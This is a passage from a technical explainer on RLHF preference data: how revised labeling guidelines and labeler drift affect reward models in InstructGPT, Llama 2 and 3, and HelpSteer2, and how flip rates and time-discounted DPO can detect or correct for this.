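Under the final instructions, a response to a question with a false premise should correct the premise instead of calling the answer unclear. Yet when InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its response began with a statement that there was no clear answer. The humility instruction may have contributed, but the researchers attribute the model's tendency to accept false premises to a shortage of training prompts that contain them. The examples are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

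The team could have isolated the effect of the reversal by relabeling the same training responses under the evaluation priorities, training a second reward model and policy on the new labels, and having labelers judge both policies by the same instructions. The paper reports no such experiment. Its comparisons vary the models' size, training method and data, but not the order of priorities in the labels. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect both the labels and the resulting model.

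### Why the team trained for helpfulness first

The researchers chose this mismatch deliberately. They put helpfulness first in training because doing otherwise required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. In the final evaluation, they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness because "this is what we really care about".

The main difficulty was deciding when a model should refuse. The same text can be harmful in one product and useful in another. Toxic comments are unwelcome in a chatbot, but developers may need thousands of them to train a toxicity filter. The labelers could not tell how a response would be used. A reward model trained to put harmlessness first might also have led the assistant to refuse innocent requests.

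These are good reasons to postpone refusals, and it was better to evaluate the result by the standard the team cared about than by the training standard. But postponing refusals had a drawback. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI acknowledges that models trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, and calls reliable refusal an open research problem. It also reports that the updated models it had deployed to customers used the same human feedback data, so the labels that put helpfulness first also shaped a product.

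The InstructGPT team planned to explore training models to refuse some instructions, preferably with limits that each application could adjust. This would make some old comparisons misleading, because a labeler who put helpfulness first would tend to choose a harmful answer over a refusal. With adjustable limits, the better response would also depend on the application, so a labeler's choice would not be enough without that context. In 2023, Meta handled the conflict between helpfulness and safety differently, training a separate reward model for each for Llama 2.

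## Llama 2, 2023: reward models trained on fourteen weekly batches

For Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of its Llama 2 language model, Meta had labelers compare some pairs of responses under a helpfulness guideline and others under a safety guideline, one for each of its two reward models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. During those weeks, the models producing the responses improved, new labelers joined and Meta revised its safety guidelines. Meta published no measurement that separates the effects of these three changes.

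### How the batches changed

Each labeler wrote a prompt and had to choose between responses from two variants of the model, then rate the chosen one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". For helpfulness, labelers judged how well a response fulfilled the request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behavior and chose the response that was safer under the guidelines. They also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

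The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding labelers and they worked faster with practice. The last three weeks supplied 45% of all comparisons. If Meta had reversed a criterion just before those weeks, 55% of the comparisons would still have followed the old one. In the earlier example of the long and short answers, the pooled labels would still have favored the answer preferred under the old criterion.

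Meta also told labelers to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones, and deliberately collected more conversations with several turns. The average example grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's responses, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those in its training data.

### Revised safety guidelines

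Touvron and colleagues describe the weekly collection without mentioning any change in how labelers should choose between responses. In the section on safety, however, they describe guidelines that Meta "iteratively refined and revised to include newly identified risks". They don't give dates, the number of versions, or an estimate of how many labels a revision would change. Their appendix on data annotation explains how Meta tested labelers and checked written responses, but includes no version history. They report no revision of the helpfulness guideline, though it may still have changed.

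Adding a risk to the guidelines is a narrow revision. Suppose the guidelines at first warned against unqualified medical, financial and legal advice, and Meta later added electrical work. One response gives confident instructions for rewiring a fuse box, and another recommends an electrician. A labeler working before the change might consider both safe and choose the first because it is fuller, whereas a labeler working after it would choose the second.

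There would probably be few such early labels, because the safety guidelines also told labelers which risks to write prompts about. Most prompts about fuse boxes would date from after the revision, so a reward model could learn the new rule with few old labels contradicting it. Pooling the batches is therefore fairly safe when a revision adds a topic. It is riskier when a revision changes the rule for an existing topic, for example by permitting general medical information that labelers used to reject, because the early batches would contain many prompts on that topic with labels that follow the old rule.

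### How Meta mixed the data

Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its own helpfulness comparisons, from every week, and added equal parts of safety data and open-source data. It is unclear from the paper whether the added data matched the helpfulness data in volume. The safety model's mix was 90% safety data (all Meta's safety comparisons and the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset) and 10% helpfulness data. Meta chose these proportions after extensive experiments. The 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, probably because the safety guideline gives little reason to choose between them.

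Adding each new batch to the earlier ones helps with response shift, because the reward model trains on the latest responses without losing the older ones. If the guidelines change, this method simply pools labels made under the old and new versions, since the recipe doesn't treat labels differently by date.

Meta removed safety comparisons in which the labeler had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, on the assumption that people prefer safer responses. This filter could have caught labels outdated by a guideline change, but if the safety judgments came from the same labeling session as the choice, it would catch only labelers who contradicted themselves. The early labeler in the fuse-box example considered both responses safe, so the pair would stay. If someone judged the two responses again under the revised guideline, the wiring instructions would count as unsafe and the filter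 would remove the pair. For a newly added risk, a team would only need to recheck pairs in which both responses had been judged safe, since a label can flip only where the chosen response was previously judged safe.

Meta also trained each reward model for only one epoch, or one pass through the data, because longer training led to overfitting. A single pass limits how much a model can memorize individual labeling mistakes, but the model can still learn an old rule that labelers applied consistently, because that rule is a pattern in the data.

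Separate reward models make it easier to change the priority between helpfulness and safety. In reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. For instance, one explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Since 0.21 is above the threshold, the response would earn a high reward unless the prompt was tagged. Meta could make the assistant more cautious by raising the threshold, without collecting new labels, whereas InstructGPT's single reward model learned its priorities from the labels themselves. But if the safety guideline itself is revised, the safety model still has a mix of labels made under different versions.

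### Why strong preferences became rarer

Over the 14 weeks, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvement in the models, which meant that labelers more often had to choose between two equally good responses.

This is plausible, but the labelers may also have changed how they used the scale. New recruits might have reserved "significantly better" for extreme cases, or experienced labelers might have become harder to impress. A vendor could also have told labelers to use the top rating less often. The prompts also seem to have become harder, since Meta found that later ones tended to receive lower-scoring responses.

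Meta could have separated the two explanations by hiding some early pairs among the new ones in the final week. Suppose labelers called 15% of pairs negligibly different in week 2 and 40% in week 14. If the week-14 labelers also gave that rating to 15% of the old pairs, their use of the scale has not changed, and the new pairs really are closer. If they gave it to 40% of the old pairs, a change in how they use the scale explains the whole rise. If they gave it to 25%, that change accounts for ten points of the rise and closer pairs account for the other fifteen. By the formula used for OpenAI's anchor comparisons, about 250 pairs in each week would usually be enough to detect a rise from 15% to 25%. As with those anchors, the test would not show what caused any shift.

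A cheaper check, which needs no new labels, would be to score all the pairs with one fixed reward model, trained without the strength ratings, and group them by the gap between the two scores. If labelers rated pairs with the same gap more weakly in later weeks, their use of the scale probably changed. The check depends on the reward model's accuracy, which may be lower on responses from newer models.

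### A margin that can favor old labels

The change in ratings matters because Meta used them in training. It subtracted a margin m from the score gap in the usual ranking loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Meta tested margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. When the preferred response's score leads by 1.39, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.22 to 1.79 and makes the gradient that widens the gap about four times as large. The model therefore learns to score two responses further apart when the labeler saw a large difference between them.

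Adding a margin raised accuracy on helpfulness comparisons slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with the smaller set of margins and 62.9% with the larger set. On pairs rated "significantly better", accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% and 80.7%, respectively.

In a dataset with mixed guidelines, the margin can give old labels extra influence. In the screw example, labelers under the old guideline might have called the long answer, A, "significantly better". Under the new one they choose B only because it is shorter, so they might call it "slightly better". If half the labels are old and half new, an ordinary ranking loss gives the two answers equal scores. With margins of 3 and 1, the average loss is

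½ · [−log σ(d − 3)] + ½ · [−log σ(−d − 1)],

where d is A's lead over B. The loss is smallest where 3 − d = d + 1, so A leads by 1. New labels would have to make up about 57% of the data to bring the two answers level.

Meta's early batches had more strong ratings, so their labels carried larger margins on average. That is the intended effect if the responses in those early pairs differed more in quality. But if labelers gave the top rating less readily over time, the same difference in quality would get a larger margin in week 2 than in week 14.

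A later method estimates the strength of a preference without asking labelers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each on the same data in a different order, and averaged the gap between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the models as a group favored the rejected response. Many of these labels were probably mistakes. In a validation set, GPT-4's labels matched only 16.4% of the 500 labels with the lowest average gap, compared with 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth of the training data made those pairs useful for training.

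This would be a dangerous way to clean a dataset that spans a guideline revision. If 70% of the labels follow the old guideline, all ten models will probably learn the old preference. Labels that are correct under the new guideline would then look like mistakes, and flipping them would erase the revision from the data. The method is safer when all the labels follow a single guideline version.

### Accuracy under the other guideline

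Meta tested each reward model on labels from both guidelines. The table shows how often the models predicted the labelers' choices, by strength of preference.

| Labelers' rating | Helpfulness labels: helpfulness model | Helpfulness labels: safety model | Safety labels: safety model | Safety labels: helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
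| Better | 67.5% | 57.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 53.8% | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 52.2% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| All | 63.2% | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.8% |

On helpfulness labels, the safety model was seven points less accurate than the helpfulness model and slightly less accurate than GPT-4, which matched 58.6% of these labels when asked to choose the best answer. On safety labels, the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points less accurate than the safety model. The training data mix probably explains much of this asymmetry, since the helpfulness model trained on a substantial amount of safety data and the safety model on little helpfulness data. The prompts also differed, so these figures do not measure how many labels would change if people judged the same pairs under the other guideline.

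Training on the wrong data hurt accuracy most where labelers were surest. On helpfulness labels, the two reward models' accuracy differed by 16 points for "significantly better" pairs and 2.5 points for near-ties. A team looking for signs of a guideline change should therefore start with strongly rated pairs. In an average over all pairs, a growing share of near-ties can make two different standards look almost the same.

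Meta also mixed in about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, whose creators had used different criteria and sources of text. It began with this data while waiting for its own, and kept it because experiments showed that it didn't make the reward models worse. Meta hoped that the variety would help the models generalize and make their scores harder to exploit.

This is encouraging for pooling in general, but less so for pooling labels from different guideline versions. The text of a Reddit summary is a strong clue to the standard behind its label, and two consecutive weeks of Meta's data would offer far fewer such clues. The helpfulness model predicted 75.5% of choices in OpenAI's summarization data and 72.0% in Anthropic's helpfulness data, both well above its accuracy on Meta's own labels, which fits this explanation.

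### Testing each batch separately

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and combined them into one test set for helpfulness and one for safety. This gives older batches more weight in the test sets than in the training data. If all 14 batches contributed equally, the first seven would make up half of the test comparisons, although they supplied only 20% of the data. The last batch would make up 7% of the test comparisons, although it supplied 18% of the data.

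A combined test set can therefore hide a failure on the newest standard. Suppose a reward model scores 63% on each of the first 12 batches. Meta then revises the guideline, collects two more batches and retrains on everything. The extra data raises accuracy on the old batches to 64.5%, but the model scores only 55% on the two new ones. The combined accuracy is

(12 × 64.5% + 2 × 55%) / 14 = 63.1%.

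Overall accuracy has risen slightly, but the model is barely better than chance on the current guideline. Meta found that accuracy was still improving as each week's data arrived. This is good evidence that more labels helped on average, but weak evidence that they helped equally under every guideline version.

Since the held-out comparisons came from known batches, Meta could also have reported accuracy week by week. With 1,000 comparisons and accuracy near 63%, the margin of error is about plus or minus three points, so the fall to 55% would be detectable. But a clause that applies to 2% of pairs would affect only about 20 of them, so it needs its own test set.

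As in OpenAI's summarization project, lower accuracy in a new batch may only mean that its pairs are harder. With the accuracies for each rating in the table, the helpfulness model would score 66.6% overall on a batch in which the four ratings, from strongest to weakest, made up 25%, 30%, 25% and 20% of the pairs. If the shares became 10%, 25%, 30% and 35%, it would score 62.4%, even though its accuracy for each rating had not changed. Comparing batches within each rating removes this effect if labelers still use the ratings in the same way.

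*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper, describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team used reward models to compare each new version with the previous one on two sets of prompts. Version 12 won 70.7% of the comparisons on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. The simple average, 57.2%, would have concealed the problem, since successful versions typically won 50–65% on user prompts. When Meta released version 12, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a controlled test. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards treated a large difference between the two win rates as a warning. Separating test sets in this way would also help to reveal a guideline change, although that was not the cause here.

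### All comparisons or only the latest

Meta fine-tuned the third version of Llama 2-Chat trained by reinforcement learning on the best responses from the second version only, and the new model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best responses from all earlier versions, which largely solved the problem. Although these were model responses rather than preference labels, the result gave Meta a reason to be wary of discarding older data, which may contain something that recent data lacks.

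For Llama 3, Meta used both approaches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes six rounds of training. In each, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far. It also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model to favor chosen responses over rejected ones without a reward model. For DPO, it mainly used the latest batches, because their responses were closer to what the current model would write.

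The difference is due to response shift. A reward model has to score many kinds of responses, so older examples remain useful, whereas DPO works better on text similar to the model's own. If the guideline had changed, using recent batches would have removed many outdated labels from DPO, but not from the reward model. The team used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 responses for each prompt, then fine-tuned the language model on the chosen responses, so an old standard in the reward model could still shape the assistant.

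The Llama Team dropped the margin, which had become less useful as the dataset grew. It also discarded comparisons with the two weakest ratings, although Llama 2's reward models had trained on them. This filter can increase the share of older data. Suppose an early and a recent batch each contain 100,000 comparisons, and labelers gave one of the two strongest ratings to 60% of the first but only 35% of the second. Filtering would reduce the recent batch's share of the data from 50% to 37%. If the guidelines added a tie-breaking rule like the length clause, the filter might also remove most of the labels based on that rule.

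The labeling task for Llama 3 also changed as the models improved. For tool use, such as web searches, labelers began with single turns, moved on to whole dialogues and finally judged multi-step tasks and data analysis. The team also reviewed the collected data and gave labelers systematic feedback. The paper does not report how these changes affected which response labelers chose when given the same pair.

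Experiments on whether to keep old comparisons have mostly held the labeling standard fixed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of training, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts, with a large reward model as the labeler throughout. They trained smaller reward models on all the rounds' data, on the latest round only, or on a sample from all rounds no larger than a single round. Training on all the data gave the best results. The mixed sample was only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit probably came from having more data. Because the labeling standard never changed, old labels were as correct as new ones. The result supports keeping old comparisons after a response shift but cannot show whether to keep them after a guideline change.

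The same limit applies to a method that reweights old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes weighting each comparison by how likely the current model is to write its two responses, relative to the model that wrote them. If the current model is a tenth as likely to write a pair, the pair gets a tenth of the weight. This adapts the reward model to new responses without new labels. But the weight depends only on the responses, so an old label keeps its full influence if the current model is still as likely to write the same pair, even when the guideline behind the label no longer applies. Non-stationary DPO instead discounts comparisons by age.

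Nie and colleagues did revise the questions they asked labelers about response quality, in light of user feedback, new features such as image generation, and failures they wanted to fix. They trained their preference models on "consolidated" datasets, which could mean that they kept earlier batches or that they dropped them. Throughout, they asked labelers whether a response wrongly refused a request and whether it repeated a stock pattern. Answers to these two questions can be compared across all 15 versions, as long as labelers continued to understand the questions in the same way.

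## HelpSteer2, 2024: the same responses labeled twice under different instructions

Double labeling is the most direct way to test whether two guideline versions produce the same judgments. People label the same pairs under both versions, and the team counts how many choices differ. Because the responses stay the same, a shift in the responses cannot explain the result. But people also disagree with each other, and with their own earlier choices, when the instructions stay the same. The team therefore needs to know the share of choices that differ when people label pairs twice under one version, because only differences beyond that baseline are evidence about the revision.

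HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, comes close to this design. Labelers rated responses one at a time and also compared them in pairs, with separate written instructions for each task. The task format changed along with the instructions, so comparing the two sets of labels cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

### Two ratings, then a comparison

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US-based contractors hired through Scale AI scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The published data covers 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

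*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released the comparisons later, but labelers had made them in the same task as the ratings. After scoring both responses, each labeler chose one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" and wrote a justification. Labelers could declare both responses invalid but could not call a tie.

The two sets of instructions differ in substance. The helpfulness rating depended on how well a response matched the spirit of the request, and labelers described verbosity separately. The comparison guideline prioritized following instructions, then correctness, then formatting. It also told labelers to penalize unnecessary length and to choose the shorter response if two tied on everything else. This tie-breaking rule resembles the length clause in the screw example.

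Doing both tasks in one sitting keeps the labelers the same and leaves no time for their standards to drift. However, someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 will probably prefer the first when comparing them. The ratings and comparisons would probably have matched less closely if they had been collected in separate sessions.

### Cohen's kappa, before and after filtering

Both papers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement two people would reach by chance:

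κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if both people answered at random while keeping their overall proportions of each answer. If each picks response A half the time, p_e is 50%, and 73% agreement gives κ = 0.46. If each marks 90% of responses as safe, p_e is 82%, and 85% agreement gives only κ = 0.17.

Kappa (κ) is useful when one answer dominates, but it can mislead. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 items, yet κ was 0.000. One of them must have given the same answer every time, so the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figure for this reason. When the two responses appear in random order, each side wins about half the time, and κ is the agreement rate on a different scale.

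NVIDIA used a weighted κ that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between "much better" labels favoring opposite responses (−3 and +3) counts nine times as much as one between "slightly better" labels (−1 and +1).

| Stage | κ, helpfulness ratings | κ, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After intermediate steps | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.878 |

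In one of the intermediate steps for the ratings, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidance on edge cases during collection, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.387. But Scale AI also removed labelers who often disagreed with others, and the team kept only the three closest labels for each response. Both steps raise agreement regardless of the guidelines. For example, if five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three always match, so the three closest labels agree perfectly. It is therefore unknown how much the clarifications contributed to the increase.

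The filters removed about half of the ratings. For the comparisons, the team again kept the three closest choices. It then dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three differed widely and the 22% where their average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The dropped pairs include many where the choice was close, and a small change in instructions is most likely to change those choices, so a flip rate measured on the filtered data would probably be too low.

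The first labels had almost the same κ in both tasks, but the tasks may still have measured different things. For pairs like the one in the screw example, each labeler might choose the long answer 84% of the time under the old guideline and the short answer 84% of the time under the new one. Two labelers would then agree on 73% of pairs if they used the same guideline but only 27% if they used different ones, and κ would fall from 0.46 to −0.46.

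### How closely the ratings matched the comparisons

The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the labelers' preference between them (r = 0.90). Many of the mismatches were pairs tied in one format but not the other, which made up about a fifth of the data. The ratings were equal for about 27% of pairs, and in 45.5% of those the labelers still preferred one response overall. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the ratings differed but the preferences averaged to zero.

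Wang and colleagues take the 45.5% as evidence that comparisons pick up differences too small for a five-point rating scale. That is plausible, but some of these preferences would appear by chance. If three people choose between the two "slightly better" options by coin toss, all three will agree a quarter of the time, and the pair then counts as having a preference. The instructions may also have contributed, since only the comparison guideline told labelers to break ties by length.

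The study by Bansal and colleagues shows how much a baseline can change the conclusion. They reported that ratings and comparisons disagreed 58% of the time, counting a tie in only one format as a full disagreement. They also reported that people agreed with each other on comparisons 62.7% of the time, but counted a tie from only one person as half an agreement. With the same half credit, their published breakdown gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent effect of the format. This comparison is rough, because the labels in the two calculations may not be equally noisy.

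### Reward models trained on one or both

NVIDIA tested its reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better response with a worse one. All the models below started from the same version of Llama 3.1.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons only | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 93.7% |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to comparisons | 92.9% |
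| Comparisons, then ratings | 92.2% |

Training on the direct comparisons improved a model already trained on ratings, while training on comparisons derived from the ratings did not. This suggests that the direct comparisons contain information the ratings lack. But the gaps are small, the standard error on 2,985 tasks is about half a point, and the team picked the best version of each model by its score on the same benchmark.

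The team got clearer results from a second test, in which they used DPO to train one assistant on the direct comparisons and another on the converted ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge responses against a reference model's, the length-corrected win rate was 40.4% for the assistant trained on comparisons and 32.6% for the one trained on ratings. The comparison-trained assistant also wrote shorter responses on another benchmark, averaging 1,502 characters against 1,609. The comparison guideline's rules on length would produce this difference, but the change of format could also be responsible.

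A team can train a model on ratings first and then on comparisons, instead of pooling them, so that the comparisons can correct what the model learned from the ratings. The team could try the same with labels from old and new guideline versions. NVIDIA's result only weakly supports this, since its two sets of labels mostly agreed.

The written justifications did not make the reward models more accurate, but they could help identify which labels to check after the guidelines are revised. A language model classified about 20% of a sample of them as discussing how concise or focused the responses were. If NVIDIA dropped the tie-break on length, it could start by checking the slight preferences justified on those grounds.

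### How often choices change when the instructions stay the same

Having several people label the same items provides a baseline for disagreement between people. Measuring one person's consistency over time requires giving that person the same items again, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a recent exception. In its three-day retest, participants preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other response. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could be from about 57% to 79%. A team that had revised its guideline during those three days might have attributed the change in about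 a third of the labels to the revision.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two larger datasets for people who had scored very similar items more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
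|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of scores | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Typical (median) person's inconsistency rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But most of the 136 PRISM cases are not exact repeats, as the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it all matched in only 44. The inconsistency rate also depends on how the researchers select pairs, since a check on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs found 55% inconsistent.

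These figures show that inconsistency is common among ordinary labelers and can bias the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labelers gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A change in labelers can therefore look like a change in guideline, so a team should assign labelers to the two versions at random. The figures cannot serve directly as a baseline for comparisons between responses, because a person in a bad mood may score every response 20 points lower without changing which one they prefer.

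The baseline also has to match the design of the test. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, every new rating was within one point of the old one, but different annotators agreed only weakly on overall similarity (Krippendorff's α = 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The baseline should therefore come from repeat labels by the same people if the same people label under both versions, and from pairs of different people otherwise.

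### From changed labels to flipped pairs

Suppose different people label under each version. Let a be the rate at which two labelers agree under one version, and f the share of pairs on which the revision flips the majority answer. On the other pairs, a labeler using the old version and one using the new version still agree with probability a. On a flipped pair, they agree only where two labelers under a single version would have disagreed, which has probability 1 − a. Agreement across versions is therefore

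c = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − (2a − 1)f.

With a = 0.73, about the rate in OpenAI's projects, this is 0.73 − 0.46f. If the revision flips 10% of pairs, agreement falls to 68.4%. A simple count would show different choices on 31.6% of pairs, but 27% would have differed anyway. To recover the flip rate, the team rearranges the formula:

f = (a − c) / (2a − 1) = (0.73 − 0.684) / 0.46 = 10%.

This assumes that labelers work independently and that the flipped pairs are as clear-cut as the rest. The second assumption often fails. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two comparisons from OpenAI's summarization data, each with 22 votes. One split 11 to 11, so it has no majority to flip, and the other was unanimous. If a revision flips 10% of pairs, all of them close ones on which labelers normally agree 60% of the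 time, overall agreement falls just two points, to 71%, and the formula gives a flip rate of 4% rather than the true 10%.

The formula also assumes that labels are equally noisy under both versions. A clarification can break this assumption without flipping anything. Suppose agreement is 65% under the old wording and 82% under the new, and every majority answer stays the same. Agreement across versions is then about 72%. A team that used 82% as its only baseline would report that 16% of pairs had flipped. With a baseline for each version, it can use

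f = ½ · [1 − (2c − 1) / √((2a_old − 1)(2a_new − 1))],

which correctly gives zero here, provided the pairs are about equally clear-cut.

By the formula for OpenAI's anchor comparisons, detecting a 10% flip rate takes two groups of about 1,530 pairs, one labeled twice under the same guideline version and the other labeled once under each version. The estimate would still be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Detecting a 5% flip rate takes about 6,000 pairs in each group.

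Replacing each single label with the majority vote of three labelers reduces the noise, so about 390 pairs per group are enough to detect a 10% flip rate. The total falls from about 6,100 labels to 4,700. The reduction is smaller if much of the disagreement comes from close pairs, where extra votes may not settle the answer.

### Reporting flips by topic

A clause that flips the label on every pair about medication doses, 2% of the total, lowers overall agreement only from 73% to 72.1%. A team would need about 37,000 pairs per group to detect that change. Among the medication pairs alone, agreement falls from 73% to 27%, which a few dozen pairs are enough to show. A random sample of 1,530 pairs would contain about 30 of them, so the team may be able to find the change in its existing data by breaking the results down by topic. Checking many topics will produce some false alarms, so the team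 should confirm any large change on new pairs.

The baseline also needs to be broken down by topic. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. For questions about Goldman Sachs executives' education, 5% of people gave the two prompts harm scores more than 30 points apart. For requests to reverse-engineer an app, 22% did, and for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did. A team that used one baseline for all topics would overestimate the effect of a revision on topics like the reactor and underestimate it on topics like the executives.

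## Non-stationary DPO: giving old labels less weight

A team that suspects its labeling standard has changed can keep all its old labels and give each one less weight as it ages. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added this discount to direct preference optimization (DPO) and called the method non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). They tested it on simulated changes in preference, none of which came from a revised guideline.

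### A discount in the loss

DPO trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Meta also used it for Llama 3. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert dates the original paper to May 2023 and calls it a breakthrough in making research on such training accessible.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each response one fixed score. Son and colleagues use a version in which scores depend on time, which statisticians have also applied to sports tournaments:

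P(A preferred to B at step t) = σ(r_A(t) − r_B(t))

The past runs from step 1 to step T − 1, and T is the present. NS-DPO doesn't estimate separate scores for every step. It fits only the scores at T and treats older comparisons as weaker evidence about them:

loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The sum covers all comparisons, and t is the step at which a labeler made each one. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, one from the step before has a weight of γ, and the weight shrinks by the same factor with each further step. As γ approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary loss. The score of a response comes from the language model itself:

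r = τ · log(π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt))

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. A response therefore scores well if training has made it more likely. A larger τ keeps the model closer to the reference.

### How much weight old labels keep

With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps. The table shows how much influence old labels keep in a dataset of 100 steps, with the same number of comparisons at each step.

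| First step with new labels | Old labels' share of the data | Share of total weight, γ = 0.95 | Share of total weight, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% | 12% |
| 91 | 90% | 60% | 35% |

In the earlier pooling example, 70% of the labels were old, and the new guideline cut the long answer's win rate from 80% to 20%. Pooling all the labels equally still favored the long answer, with a gap of 0.49. If the new labels fill the last 30 of 100 steps, a discount of 0.95 cuts the old labels' share of the weight to 21%. The fitted probability for the long answer then falls to 0.21 × 0.8 + 0.79 × 0.2 = 33%, and the gap falls to −0.73. The fitted preference now favors the other answer, as the new guideline does, but the gap is only about half the −1.39 that new labels alone would give.

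Discounting also makes the estimate noisier, even if the team's standard never changed, because the estimate effectively relies on fewer labels. The number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same amount of noise is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 10,000 comparisons over 100 steps and γ = 0.95, that number is about 3,850.

### Simulated changes of standard

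Son and colleagues made their own datasets so they would know exactly when preferences changed. They spread comparisons over 100 time steps, trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on them, and tested it on preferences at step 101. Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which the trained model scored the preferred response higher.

One dataset used 10,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. The researchers assigned each pair to a step at random and used two existing reward models to label the better response. PairRM labeled the pairs in the early steps, and ArmoRM labeled those from step 51, 66 or 81 onward, as well as the 500 test pairs. The researchers varied, from 50% to 100%, the share of training pairs that the two models labeled differently.

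Another dataset used 15,000 pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Early labels followed ArmoRM's helpfulness score and later ones its safety score, a reversal much like the one between InstructGPT's training and evaluation instructions. The switch was sudden in some runs, while in others the two scores were blended over the middle third of the steps. The printed formula swaps their weights during the blend, apparently by mistake.

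Ordinary DPO did worse as more pairs flipped and as the change came later, which left fewer new labels. With late changes that flipped most pairs, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 points. With the gradual change from helpfulness to safety, it won by more than 10 points. But on UltraFeedback, the two methods performed about equally when 70% or fewer of the pairs flipped.

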